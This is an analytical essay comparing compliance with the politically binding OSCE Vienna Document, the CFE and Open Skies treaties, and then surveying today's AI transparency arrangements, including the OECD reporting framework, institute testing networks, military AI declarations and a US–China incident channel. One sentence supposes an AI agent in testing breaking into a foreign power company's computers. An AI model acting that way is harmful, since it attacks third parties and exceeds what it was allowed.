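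The human rights provisions had the same status, which presumably made them easier for Moscow to sign, but Moscow still faced complaints about them. Sixteen months after the summit, the US Department of State's *First Semiannual Report on the Implementation of the Helsinki Final Act* described a series of formal diplomatic approaches to the Soviet government about implementation. The department also considered that the West had established human rights as a legitimate subject of discussion between East and West. The political commitment had given Washington grounds to raise matters that Moscow might otherwise have called internal.

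### Neutral and newly independent states

The evidence is mixed for the claim, stressed in some accounts, that the political form made room for neutral countries. Switzerland brought a draft treaty to the Helsinki talks that would have required states to accept binding settlement of virtually all their disputes. The other states made no real progress on it and left it to a later meeting of experts. At least one neutral country therefore wanted stronger legal obligations than the large powers would accept. Neutral states were absent from the CFE treaty because its negotiators were balancing two alliances, not because neutral states objected to treaties.

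The argument works better for the countries that became independent in 1991. The former Soviet republics joined the CSCE by accepting all its existing commitments in a letter, and no other state had to ratify anything. Before the CFE Treaty could enter into force, its parties had to agree on how to divide the Soviet Union's obligations among the new states.

A political text also let a large group adopt standards that few of them would have written into law, such as the Code of Conduct's rules on democratic control of armed forces. Hennig recounts in *The Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security* that some governments at first wanted a compendium of norms. The 52 leaders at the Budapest summit approved the finished Code on 6 December 1994, and it took effect less than four weeks later. Their parliaments would probably not have all ratified a treaty on that subject, especially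 within a month.

### The OSCE's own legal status

The OSCE itself is not founded on a treaty either, and states still disagree about whether it has international legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law in its own name. The United Nations has this capacity, so it can conclude treaties and bring claims against governments.

In Rome in 1993, ministers recommended instead that each state grant CSCE staff certain immunities and give CSCE institutions legal capacity under its national law, so that the institutions could sign contracts, own property and go to court. States did this unevenly. In 2007 negotiators drafted a convention that would have settled the matter for all of them, but the states did not adopt it. Russia wanted a founding charter as well, and the United States did not want to turn the OSCE into a treaty-based organisation.

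Some lawyers argue that the OSCE has acquired legal personality anyway, because governments treat it as a separate body and sign agreements with it. Austria, for example, concluded a headquarters agreement with the OSCE in 2017. Others reply that an organisation's legal personality comes from the will of its states, and that the OSCE's states have repeatedly failed to agree on it. The first view seems closer to how governments behave, but relying on it means that the OSCE, which has staff in many countries, might have to prove its legal personality in court.

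The gap causes little trouble for the Forum's measures. The host state gives visiting national inspectors diplomatic privileges during their stay, so they don't need the OSCE to protect them. When states need a formal keeper for a text, they can ask a government, as the CFE parties asked the Netherlands and the Helsinki leaders asked Finland.

A body that only provides meeting rooms, a network and a small secretariat can manage without settled legal personality, but the lack of it becomes a bigger problem if the OSCE is to do more itself. An OSCE inspectorate would need immunity in every country it visited, and an archive of confidential information would need protection from searches and court orders wherever it was kept. Without a convention, the OSCE has to arrange such protection country by country, and governments may hesitate to hand over secrets until it has done so.

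### What theorists expect of political promises

Lawyers and political scientists often call such commitments "soft law", and they disagree about how far states can be expected to keep them. Schachter is fairly optimistic, arguing that a government that makes a serious political promise expects to keep it and relies on others to do the same, so the lack of legal remedies need not make much difference.

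Charles Lipson is more doubtful. In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), he notes that no world government enforces treaties either. A treaty adds a very public pledge, which puts more of a state's reputation at stake. Governments choose informal agreements to move quickly, avoid ratification, keep the terms easy to change and make a less visible promise. These reasons fit the Vienna Document quite well, except for the last, since states publish it and praise it at summits. Lipson's argument implies that states will abandon an informal agreement more readily when circumstances change, because breaking it does less damage to their reputation.

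Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), divide the question into three parts: how binding an agreement is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives to a third party such as a court. An agreement can be hard in one respect and soft in another. The Vienna Document is precise, but it is not legally binding and gives almost no authority to any third party. The CFE treaty was precise and legally binding, but it also left judgement to the parties. Abbott and Snidal expect harder commitments to be more credible because violations have worse consequences. They also expect states to prefer softer commitments when the future is uncertain or the subject touches on sovereignty, and both conditions apply to military secrecy.

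Kal Raustiala objects to the idea of a scale from soft to hard. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal form from how far it requires states to change their behaviour and how well it lets them monitor one another. States may trade these features against each other, for example by accepting a legally binding text with weak demands. High compliance may then show only that an agreement required little change.

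The Stockholm Document supports part of this argument, since states accepted on-site inspection in a text without legal force. The inspections were very few, and military establishments in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had resisted them. In a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, Lundin argues that the inspections were valuable mainly because they created confidence that states intended to comply with a politically binding agreement. Monitoring could thus provide some of the assurance that people usually expect from legal status.

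The CFE treaty and the Vienna Document covered many of the same armies in the same years, which makes them a rare opportunity to compare these predictions. The comparison is imperfect because the treaty required states to destroy tanks and aircraft, while the Vienna Document mostly required them to share information. If Lipson is right, a government under pressure should abandon the Vienna Document first. Raustiala's argument suggests that it would first abandon whichever agreement constrained its forces more, even if that was the treaty.

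## Did the political status make states comply less?

The Vienna Document's political status probably did not make states comply less, judging by the order in which they withdrew from agreements. Russia suspended the CFE treaty 14 years before it last submitted its Vienna Document data. The United States and Russia both left the Open Skies Treaty while still taking part in the Vienna Document. Lipson's argument implies the opposite order, with governments under pressure dropping their informal promises first.

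The Vienna Document failed differently. No state has left it, but some have stopped carrying out parts of it, in a few cases for a decade or more, and did not need permission to stop.

Simonet calls the three agreements the "three pillars" of conventional arms control in Europe. The largest military powers belonged to all of them, which makes a comparison possible.

| | CFE treaty | Open Skies Treaty | Vienna Document |
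|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Legally binding | Legally binding | Politically binding |
| Turning point | Russia suspended it, December 2007 | The United States left, November 2020 | Russia stopped accepting inspections, January 2022 |
| What followed | Russia left and NATO states suspended it, November 2023; Ukraine moved to suspend it, July 2025 | Russia left, December 2021 | Czechia suspended its commitments towards Russia, July 2022; Ukraine and then Russia refused to join the 2023 data exchange |
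| States that have formally left | Russia | United States, Russia | None |

### How states left the treaties

A week after Russia left the CFE treaty, Zhdanova (2023) presented Russia's reasons to the Forum in *О реакции западных государств на выход России из ДОВСЕ*. Russia had ratified the adapted version of the treaty, but Western states had refused to, on what Zhdanova called invented pretexts. NATO kept admitting new countries, which in Moscow's view let it get round the original limits. Russia therefore suspended the treaty in 2007, and in 2015 it stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group. The "last straw" was Finland's entry into NATO in 2023, together with the prospect that foreign troops would be stationed there and that Sweden would join too.

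Russia's withdrawal from the CFE treaty took effect on 7 November 2023. NATO's members announced the same day that they would suspend the treaty because they would not accept complying while Russia did not, as Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* reports. The United States based its suspension on a fundamental change of circumstances, a ground that general treaty law recognises. It cited Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine, another party to the treaty.

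Zhdanova objected to how the NATO states suspended the treaty, arguing that Russia in 2007 had put the question to both houses of parliament, notified every party, gone through a conference and observed the treaty's deadlines. NATO countries had still called that suspension unlawful because the treaty did not mention suspension, and now they were suspending the treaty themselves with a simple announcement. The point about consistency is fair, but the dispute was about procedure and did not bring any state back into the treaty.

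The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left that November. It accused Russia of breaking the treaty by restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia's breakaway regions. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* lists the withdrawal as one of several ways the Trump administration was dismantling American arms control commitments, so Russian conduct was probably not the whole reason. Russia followed in December 2021, saying the remaining NATO parties would not promise not to share their images of Russian territory with the United States.

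Both governments used the treaty's withdrawal clause. Legal force can make an agreement harder to break, but it did not oblige either government to stay in the treaty.

### The refusals of 2022 and 2023

Problems with carrying out the Vienna Document began in January 2022, six months before the Czech decision to which Russia traces the breakdown of the document's data exchange. On 11 January Russia accepted a Latvian inspection due to begin in Bryansk, near the borders with Belarus and Ukraine. Ten days later it cancelled the visit, citing COVID-19, according to the US State Department (2023). On the day it invaded Ukraine, Russia extended its pause on inspections until 21 March. In May it made the pause indefinite, again citing the Omicron variant.

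Russia also gave no notice of the troops it had gathered for the invasion, and said that none of its activities required notice. The State Department's estimates make this very hard to believe. Near Belgorod alone there were 22 battalion groups, each with a nominal strength of 750 soldiers, or about 16,500 in all. Notice was due at 9,000 soldiers, so Russia's claim could have been true only if each group was down to about 400 soldiers and was also missing its guns and armoured vehicles.

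In July 2022 Czechia suspended its Vienna Document commitments towards Russia but kept them towards everyone else. In November Ukraine declared in an interpretative statement that it would not take part in the data exchange for 2023 and would stop sending certain routine notices. Russia missed the 15 December deadline for the exchange.

On 16 January 2023 Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, told the Forum's chair, Siniša Bencun of Bosnia and Herzegovina, in a letter that Russia would provide no information about its armed forces for that year. The date comes from European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*, quotes the letter at length but dates it to January 2022. That must be a mistake, since Gavrilov was responding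 to the Czech and Ukrainian decisions.

Gavrilov assumed that any Russian data would "for sure end up in the hands" of those two countries. He also accused 29 states of not sending certain notices on time, the Netherlands of dropping Russia from its list of recipients, and Bulgaria, France and Poland of not inviting Russian representatives to their bases. The American spokesman, Ned Price, replied that the United States was still meeting all its commitments, including those towards Russia.

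Russia had still not renounced the document. Nikolay Kobrinets, a department director at the Russian foreign ministry, told the state news agency TASS in March that Russia's next steps would depend on what the others did. He also said that Russia had never been selective about its OSCE commitments. That is hard to reconcile with its last data, for January 2022, which left out its forces in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two types of combat aircraft and a type of attack helicopter.

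The Russian complaint still has some merit. Czechia had openly made an exception to the rule that every state reports to every other, and once some states made such exceptions, Russia could reasonably say that the exchange was no longer equal. But many governments still sent Russia their figures that winter, as the US State Department (2024) points out, and got nothing in return.

Russia also missed the next deadline, in December 2023. On 15 January 2024 it sent the Forum's chair a second letter with much the same explanation. It missed the deadline again in December 2024. The only Vienna Document messages it sent in 2024 were quarterly summaries of notifications, according to the US State Department (2025).

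### Counting what went missing

Each of the 57 states is supposed to report to the other 56, which makes 57 × 56 = 3,192 one-way reporting links. Czechia's decision removed one link, from Czechia to Russia. Ukraine's and Russia's decisions removed 56 each. Together, the three decisions removed 113 links, or about 3.5% of the total.

The true figure is higher, because other states also stopped sending information to Russia, and to Belarus as its partner in the invasion. But even if ten more countries withheld their data from both, only 20 more links would disappear. Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which sent nothing to anyone in 2023 for reasons of their own, account for another 168. Adding these 168 to the 113 gives 281 missing links, just under 9% of the total.

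These numbers make the exchange look healthier than it is. Many of the 3,192 links join countries that have no reason to fear each other, and some involve microstates with hardly any soldiers to report. The missing reports cover the two armies fighting the largest war in Europe since 1945. Russia's neighbours need its figures more than any others to tell a routine change from a build-up.

Russia sent the same report to the 56 other participating states, so once it stops, no government can get a copy from another. Russia can more easily replace data that another state withholds from it, because a friendly government can pass on what it receives. Rosa-Hernández warned in 2023 that Belarus, which had announced that it would resume inspections, might do this. A Western state that withholds its data from Russia but sends it to Belarus may therefore have hidden very little.

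The last Russian report is increasingly out of date. It describes the army as it stood on 1 January 2022, before the casualties, the mobilisation and the expansion of the defence industry. No one can check these changes on the ground while Russia refuses inspections. Governments with satellites and large intelligence services can make up for some of the lost information, but smaller ones depended more on the exchange.

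### Compliance in ordinary times

Before the war in Ukraine, the Vienna Document had a good reputation. In *Success or Failure?*, Lachowski and Rotfeld agreed with the view that Europe's confidence measures were a success. They contrasted these softer measures, which survived and grew, with the "hard" talks on cutting forces in Central Europe, which ran from 1973 to 1987 and failed.

Compliance was less complete than its reputation suggested. Uzbekistan last sent its annual data on 12 February 2003, about two months late. Kyrgyzstan sent its last figures for January 2014, has never provided a substantive calendar of exercises, and has no working connection to the Communications Network. Of the states that sent no data in 2023, only Uzbekistan had stopped before 2014.

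In 2014, *Effectiveness of the Vienna Document CSBM Regime*, by Prezelj and Harangozo, assessed how experts perceived the system. The two presented the study to the Forum at a meeting that also dealt with the crisis in Ukraine, according to the OSCE's *Journal of the 766th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation*. Practitioners are well placed to judge whether a measure is useful, but their opinions cannot replace a count of what information each state sent.

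The American compliance reports come closer to such a count, although they record only what the US government chose to raise. The 2020 edition of the US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* lists three countries in its contents under the CFE treaty (Armenia, Azerbaijan and Russia) and only Russia under the Vienna Document. This is weak evidence that states kept the political agreement better than the legal one, because the list omits Uzbekistan, which had by then sent no data for 17 years.

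By February 2023, 50 states had reported for that year's exchange, an official of one participating State told Rosa Hernández. Of the rest, Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine were "on delay", Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had not reported for years, and Russia had refused. Armenia notified a delay of unspecified length every year from 2020 to 2024, blaming its conflict with Azerbaijan, and sent no data in any of those years.

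Fifty out of 57 is a respectable result for a commitment that no court can enforce, a year into a major war. It is far better than the response to voluntary requests. *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security* (2025), a study by the German foreign policy institute SWP, gives figures for two optional questionnaires that accompany the Code of Conduct.

| Information requested | Status | States that responded |
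|---|---|---|
| Annual military data, for 2023 | Politically binding | 50 of 57 |
| Women, peace and security, 2024 | Voluntary | 40 of 57 |
| Children and armed conflict, 2024 | Voluntary; a small group of states introduced it without consensus | 15 of 57 |

The subjects differ, and the questionnaire on children is fairly new, so status cannot explain the whole gap. Still, governments seem to treat a political commitment as more than a request.

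Some states respond when others remind them of their commitments. In 2023 Azerbaijan held a large exercise without giving notice under the Vienna Document, although a 2012 decision requires each state to announce at least one exercise a year, however small. American diplomats raised this in Baku that December, and Azerbaijan then reported the exercise. Turkmenistan, which had long had compliance problems, submitted its annual reports for both 2023 and 2024 and accepted every inspection in 2024. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had still submitted no data by the end of 2024, despite similar American efforts that included offers of technical help.

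### What still works

Zagorski (2024) describes the Vienna Document as "not operational" because of the war, which is about right for relations between Russia and the West but too strong for the rest of the region. SWP's study, drawing on interviews with military advisers and OSCE staff, found that states were still carrying out inspections, evaluation visits and joint training every week in late 2025, with hardly any public attention.

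The study divides the states into three groups. The large majority carry out the measures reliably. Others, mainly on NATO's eastern border, formally follow the rules but no longer give sensitive information to certain countries, a practice diplomats call "adapted implementation". The rest answer partially, selectively or not at all.

Some gaps in compliance do not match the sides that states support in the war. Belarus broke several commitments when it hosted the invasion force in 2022, yet the State Department found that it met all of them in 2023. The four states that still had an official COVID-19 pause on visits at the end of 2024 were Armenia, Russia, Tajikistan and Poland, a NATO member. Despite the pause, Tajikistan admitted inspectors that year and Poland hosted observers at an exercise.

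People interviewed for the SWP study partly credit the iMARS software, in use since 2024, for states' discipline, because states are more careful about what they submit when they know others will spot their errors. States face no penalty for not using the software.

However, the system is losing people. Several governments have cut their verification units to save money or because they could no longer justify them politically. Experienced officers are leaving, and their replacements have known the OSCE only in crisis. The Forum's working groups no longer meet, so the Secretariat runs informal workshops for the people who prepare the reports.

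In March 2026 Russia was still following the technical side of the exchange, though its own last known report dated from December 2021.

### Weighing the explanations

Legal force does not decide which commitments governments keep. Russia invaded Ukraine despite the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, which is as binding as international law gets. In the weeks after Gavrilov's letter, Russia also announced that it was suspending New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic nuclear weapons. It gave up this legally binding treaty and a politically binding data exchange in the same winter, so it was evidently not choosing between them by their legal status.

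Legal status affects how a state must justify withholding data. When Russia suspended New START, the United States called the suspension legally invalid and then withheld its own data from Moscow. Czechia had in practice done the same under the Vienna Document. But Washington had to present its refusal as a lawful countermeasure, which meant giving prior notice and keeping the measure proportionate to the breach and easy to reverse. No such conditions applied under the Vienna Document, and each government decided for itself what "adapted implementation" meant.

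The State Department uses "violation" only for legally binding agreements, where a breach may lead to legal remedies. For the Vienna Document, which is politically binding, it refers to a failure to "adhere". The milder word probably makes little difference to a government like Uzbekistan's, which has been described this way for years.

Ukraine's conduct gives Lipson some support. It refused to join the exchange under the politically binding Vienna Document in November 2022, but moved to suspend its obligations under the CFE Treaty only on 28 July 2025, more than two and a half years later, according to TASS's *Ukraine suspends its commitments under Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe*. These are the dates of formal steps, though, and a country under invasion may have stopped carrying out a treaty well before suspending it.

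The war is the best explanation for the events of 2022 and 2023. Every major refusal came just before the invasion or after it, and a state that is fighting has a reason to hide where its units are. Armenia's silence fits the same pattern, but Azerbaijan, its opponent in the same conflict, met all its commitments in 2024, according to the State Department. War seems to make governments likely to withhold information, but they still have a choice. War also cannot explain why Russia suspended the CFE treaty in 2007 or why the United States left Open Skies in 2020.

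The content of the agreements matters more for those earlier exits. Russia gave up the limits on its forces long before it stopped reporting on them, as one would expect from Raustiala's argument. The United States did something similar in 2023, when it suspended the CFE treaty but kept sending Russia its Vienna Document data.

The Vienna Document was also easy to comply with because its rules were out of date. States must give notice only of single activities that are under one operational command and involve land forces, so Russia could divide a large manoeuvre into several exercises and announce few of them. NATO states wanted to close such gaps, but after 2014 Russia would accept an update only if NATO ended its force build-ups and its "containment policy". States could therefore comply with the rules while revealing less and less of what their neighbours wanted to know, which probably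 explains some of the good compliance record before 2022.

In a contribution published by the OSCE, Russia argued that legally binding instruments make an arms control process easy to build on. It compared European arms control to a fallen bicycle, because the process stopped when NATO countries did not ratify the adapted CFE treaty. This example works against the argument, because the need to ratify a legally binding treaty stopped the process.

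This comparison cannot isolate the effect of legal form. It covers three agreements, only one of them political, which also differ in what they require and who takes part. Russia's decisions dominate all three histories, so they largely reflect one country's foreign policy. Governments may also have chosen a political text for the Vienna Document because they expected to keep those promises anyway. A fair test would need a legally binding version of the same measures with the same states, and nobody has adopted one.

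Russia, for example, worried about leaks regardless of an agreement's legal form. It left Open Skies, a legally binding treaty, because it expected NATO allies to pass their pictures to Washington, and it withheld its data under the politically binding Vienna Document because it expected other states to pass the data to Prague and Kyiv. Any agreement that shares secrets among dozens of governments has this weakness.

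No state has left the Vienna Document, but this is weaker evidence of commitment than it seems, because a government that has lost interest can stop sending reports without withdrawing, as Uzbekistan did. The CFE treaty's exit procedure did not dissuade Russia from leaving, but it made Russia's position clear to the other parties.

Russia has also left itself an easier way back to the Vienna Document. Zhdanova told the Forum that there would be no return to the old CFE treaty. Eight months earlier, Kobrinets had avoided saying anything so final about the Vienna Document. American officials expect Russia to end its invasion before it can return to full adherence, and *From crisis to strategy* (Graef 2025) also ties the future relevance of these measures to the end of the war. If the war ends, Russia could simply resume its reports, as Turkmenistan did after its lapse.

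## Who hosts AI transparency agreements today?

Advanced AI has no equivalent of the Forum. In an AI transparency agreement, states or developers undertake to tell each other defined facts about advanced AI systems, such as their capabilities, test results or incidents. At the end of 2026, several organisations and summits each host some of these arrangements, nearly all of which are voluntary. Companies publish reports about themselves, government institutes test models together, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other of incidents.

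### Companies that report to the public

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the arrangement with the most developed reporting form. It began in 2023, when the G7 countries, under Japan's presidency, started the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing a system for risks before release and publishing what it can and cannot do.

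In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. A company fills in a seven-part questionnaire on subjects including risk assessment, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers on its website, and the company is expected to update them every year. About 20 organisations had reported by spring 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no leading Chinese developer.

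The OECD does not check whether companies' answers are true. Many questions allow free-text answers, so a company can describe how it looks for dangerous capabilities without giving any results. Under the Vienna Document, another participating state can compare a unit's tank figures with last year's and send an officer to count the tanks. Readers of the OECD reports can compare companies' procedures, but they get few figures and have no right to visit the companies.

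The G7 wrote the code and called it a living document, but set no procedure for amending it. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a larger group of countries, supports the code, but these governments do not report on themselves.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom held in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu AI from China, and the number later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold. The companies also agreed to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish.

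The British government publishes the text of the commitments, but the text names no body to collect or compare the frameworks. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with a published framework. Each company chooses its own format and can rewrite its framework without asking the other signatories. The summits that might have reviewed the commitments, in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, each had a new host and a new agenda.

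Some developers are legally required to report, but to a regulator rather than to one another. Under the European Union's AI Act, the makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024, also requires its parties to report periodically to a joint conference on how they are carrying it out. But the convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence.

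### Institutes that test models together

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models. An international network of these institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding participants included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as co-ordinator.

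The network's main product is joint testing. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared their results. Small differences in how each team set up a test could change the score. This matters to anyone who wants governments to exchange test results, because two teams may test the same model honestly and still report different results.

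The institutes report results to one another as colleagues and publish some of them jointly. They have no duty to share what they learn about a particular company's model, and often could not without the company's permission. The network has no public procedure for reviewing whether participants keep their commitments, although it asks for few firm ones.

### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states agreed, for instance, that senior officials should oversee high-risk military uses of AI and that commanders should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration describes these measures as guidelines that are not legally binding.

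The declaration has more organized follow-up than its status would suggest. Representatives of the endorsing states held a first plenary near Washington in March 2024 and divided further work among three groups, led by different countries. But the declaration does not require states to send each other any information. Endorsing governments are supposed to make their support public and discuss with others how they carry out the guidelines, and each decides how much to disclose.

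The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started by the Netherlands and South Korea, are open to more countries but have kept the support of fewer powerful ones. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China supported a modest call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a "blueprint for action" that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not adopt it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

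The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. This time neither the United States nor China joined the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China still sent a delegation, led by Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, who explained the Chinese idea of "human-centered" military AI. Reuters counted 35 signatories among 85 countries.

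Each REAIM summit produces a new text, and countries choose whether to sign it. Unlike in the Forum, no single state can stop the others from adopting a text. The drawback is that a country that dislikes the new text can decline to sign it and then has no commitments under it.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

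The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under the OSCE's consensus rule, the American objection alone would have blocked the appointments. The vote did not commit the United States to co-operate with the panel, and most of the leading developers are American companies.

Neither body receives reports from states about their own systems. The panel summarises existing research, while the co-chairs of the Dialogue summarise what participants said. The Dialogue's output therefore resembles the summary of the Forum's yearly review, except that it isn't based on a year of military data. The Assembly can change either body's mandate with another resolution.

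### Washington and Beijing

The two leading AI powers have meanwhile begun an arrangement of their own, discussing guardrails for AI at President Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a protocol of best practices for keeping hostile groups from obtaining the most powerful models.

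By September, Washington also wanted a "notification mechanism" through which each country would warn the other of serious AI incidents (Dominican Republic Post, *What’s the US–China AI ‘hotline’ that Trump plans to pitch to Xi*, 2026). Bessent's counterpart in the talks before the next summit was Vice Premier He Lifeng (CBS News, *Bessent meets with Chinese counterpart ahead of Trump-Xi summit*). Officials meeting in New York discussed early warnings and sharing information about risks (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

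Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what was agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which match almost word for word. The countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and would set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had announced that both sides agreed to use the new term.

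Each account describes the channel in one sentence. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what kind of notice one side would give the other. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and it breaks into a Chinese power company's computers. The published texts do not specify whether Washington would have to report this, how quickly, or whether Beijing would have to reply. The Vienna Document's crisis procedure, by comparison, sets a 48-hour limit for replies.

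It is also unclear whether the channel would carry messages about military AI. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and channel together as the seventh of eight results. Outside that list, the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also treats the AI channel and the military memorandum separately. If an AI-controlled military drone fired by mistake, officials might first have to decide which line to use.

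In a speech on 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be closer to a transparency agreement than a hotline is, because it would happen in ordinary times. But sharing advice on how to test is much easier than sharing results. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

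The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that nobody should launch a major military operation without involving a human. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives both versions.

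A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles automatically would break a rule covering "any" military decision, but probably not one covering only the launch of major operations. It is unclear from Bessent's interview which version the presidents meant. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

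A precedent for such a promise came in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had stayed out of the Seoul blueprint, which contained a similar pledge. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand such decisions to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

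Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the 2024 statement as less than a formal agreement. Each side had decided on the policy for its own reasons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. They negotiated only when and where to announce it. Brookings suggests this as a possible model for the new dialogue. It would suit promises a government wants to keep anyway, but it seems less useful for exchanging information, since a government that reveals its test results usually wants to see the other side's in return.

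### Five functions, unevenly spread

The Forum combines all five functions in the table below, though its yearly review has broken down. Among the AI arrangements, meetings are common and the other functions are rare.

| Host or arrangement | Standing meeting | Shared channel | Fixed reporting format | Regular review | Procedure for amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework for the Hiroshima code | Partly, through the G7 and the Friends Group | No, only a public website | Yes, a questionnaire | Partly: yearly updates, no checks | No |
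| Seoul commitments | No | No | No | No | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Yes | None announced | No, but joint test methods | No | None published |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Yes, a plenary | No | No | No | No |
| REAIM summits | Irregular | No | No | No | No, a new text each time |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Yes | No | No | Of the science, not of states' conduct | Yes, by Assembly resolution |
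| US–China dialogue | Agreed, with an exchange due in November 2026 | Agreed, form not published | None published | None published | None published |

The incident channel and the reporting format, the two functions that produce comparable facts, exist in different places and serve different participants. Companies, mostly from countries on good terms with each other, use the OECD's questionnaire. The incident channel is for two rival governments, the United States and China, which have published no form for their messages. In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria, but neither government has announced that it will use it.

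### What researchers have proposed

Researchers had suggested much of this before governments took it up. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, applied the idea of confidence measures to military AI. It proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous ships and aircraft, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for ships that met at close quarters. It also proposed marking autonomous vehicles so that an opponent could recognise them, and keeping them out of certain areas.

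These ideas dealt with machines that another navy can see. Software is harder to monitor because nobody can tell from outside how much of the decision-making a computer is doing. This is the main reason the Vienna Document can't be adapted simply by replacing "tanks" with "models". A state can count tanks in satellite images, but those images wouldn't show that a model had been copied, because the original stays in place.

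Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues (2023) turned to the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Their *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* came out of a workshop held by OpenAI and a research centre at Berkeley. It discusses six measures:

- hotlines for crises
- sharing of information about incidents
- published descriptions of models and their limits
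- marks that show where content comes from
- joint exercises, including attempts to make a model misbehave
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

Companies, rather than the armed forces, would have to carry out several of these measures, since companies build the models. Governments have since adopted versions of some, though in separate places. The incident channel resembles the hotline, and the institutes' joint tests resemble shared evaluations. The workshop's participants had focused more on which measures might help than on who should run them.

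The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has approached the subject from a diplomatic perspective. In its 2023 study, *AI and International Security*, Ioana Puscas distinguished failures of the technology, such as a system breaking down in conditions it was not trained for, from its effects on relations between states, such as escalation. This distinction helps in choosing a measure. Shared testing methods may reduce failures, but a state worried by an odd movement of its neighbour's drones also needs someone to ask whether the movement was ordered or resulted from a failure. A 2024 UNIDIR paper considered how governments might develop such measures in multilateral talks.

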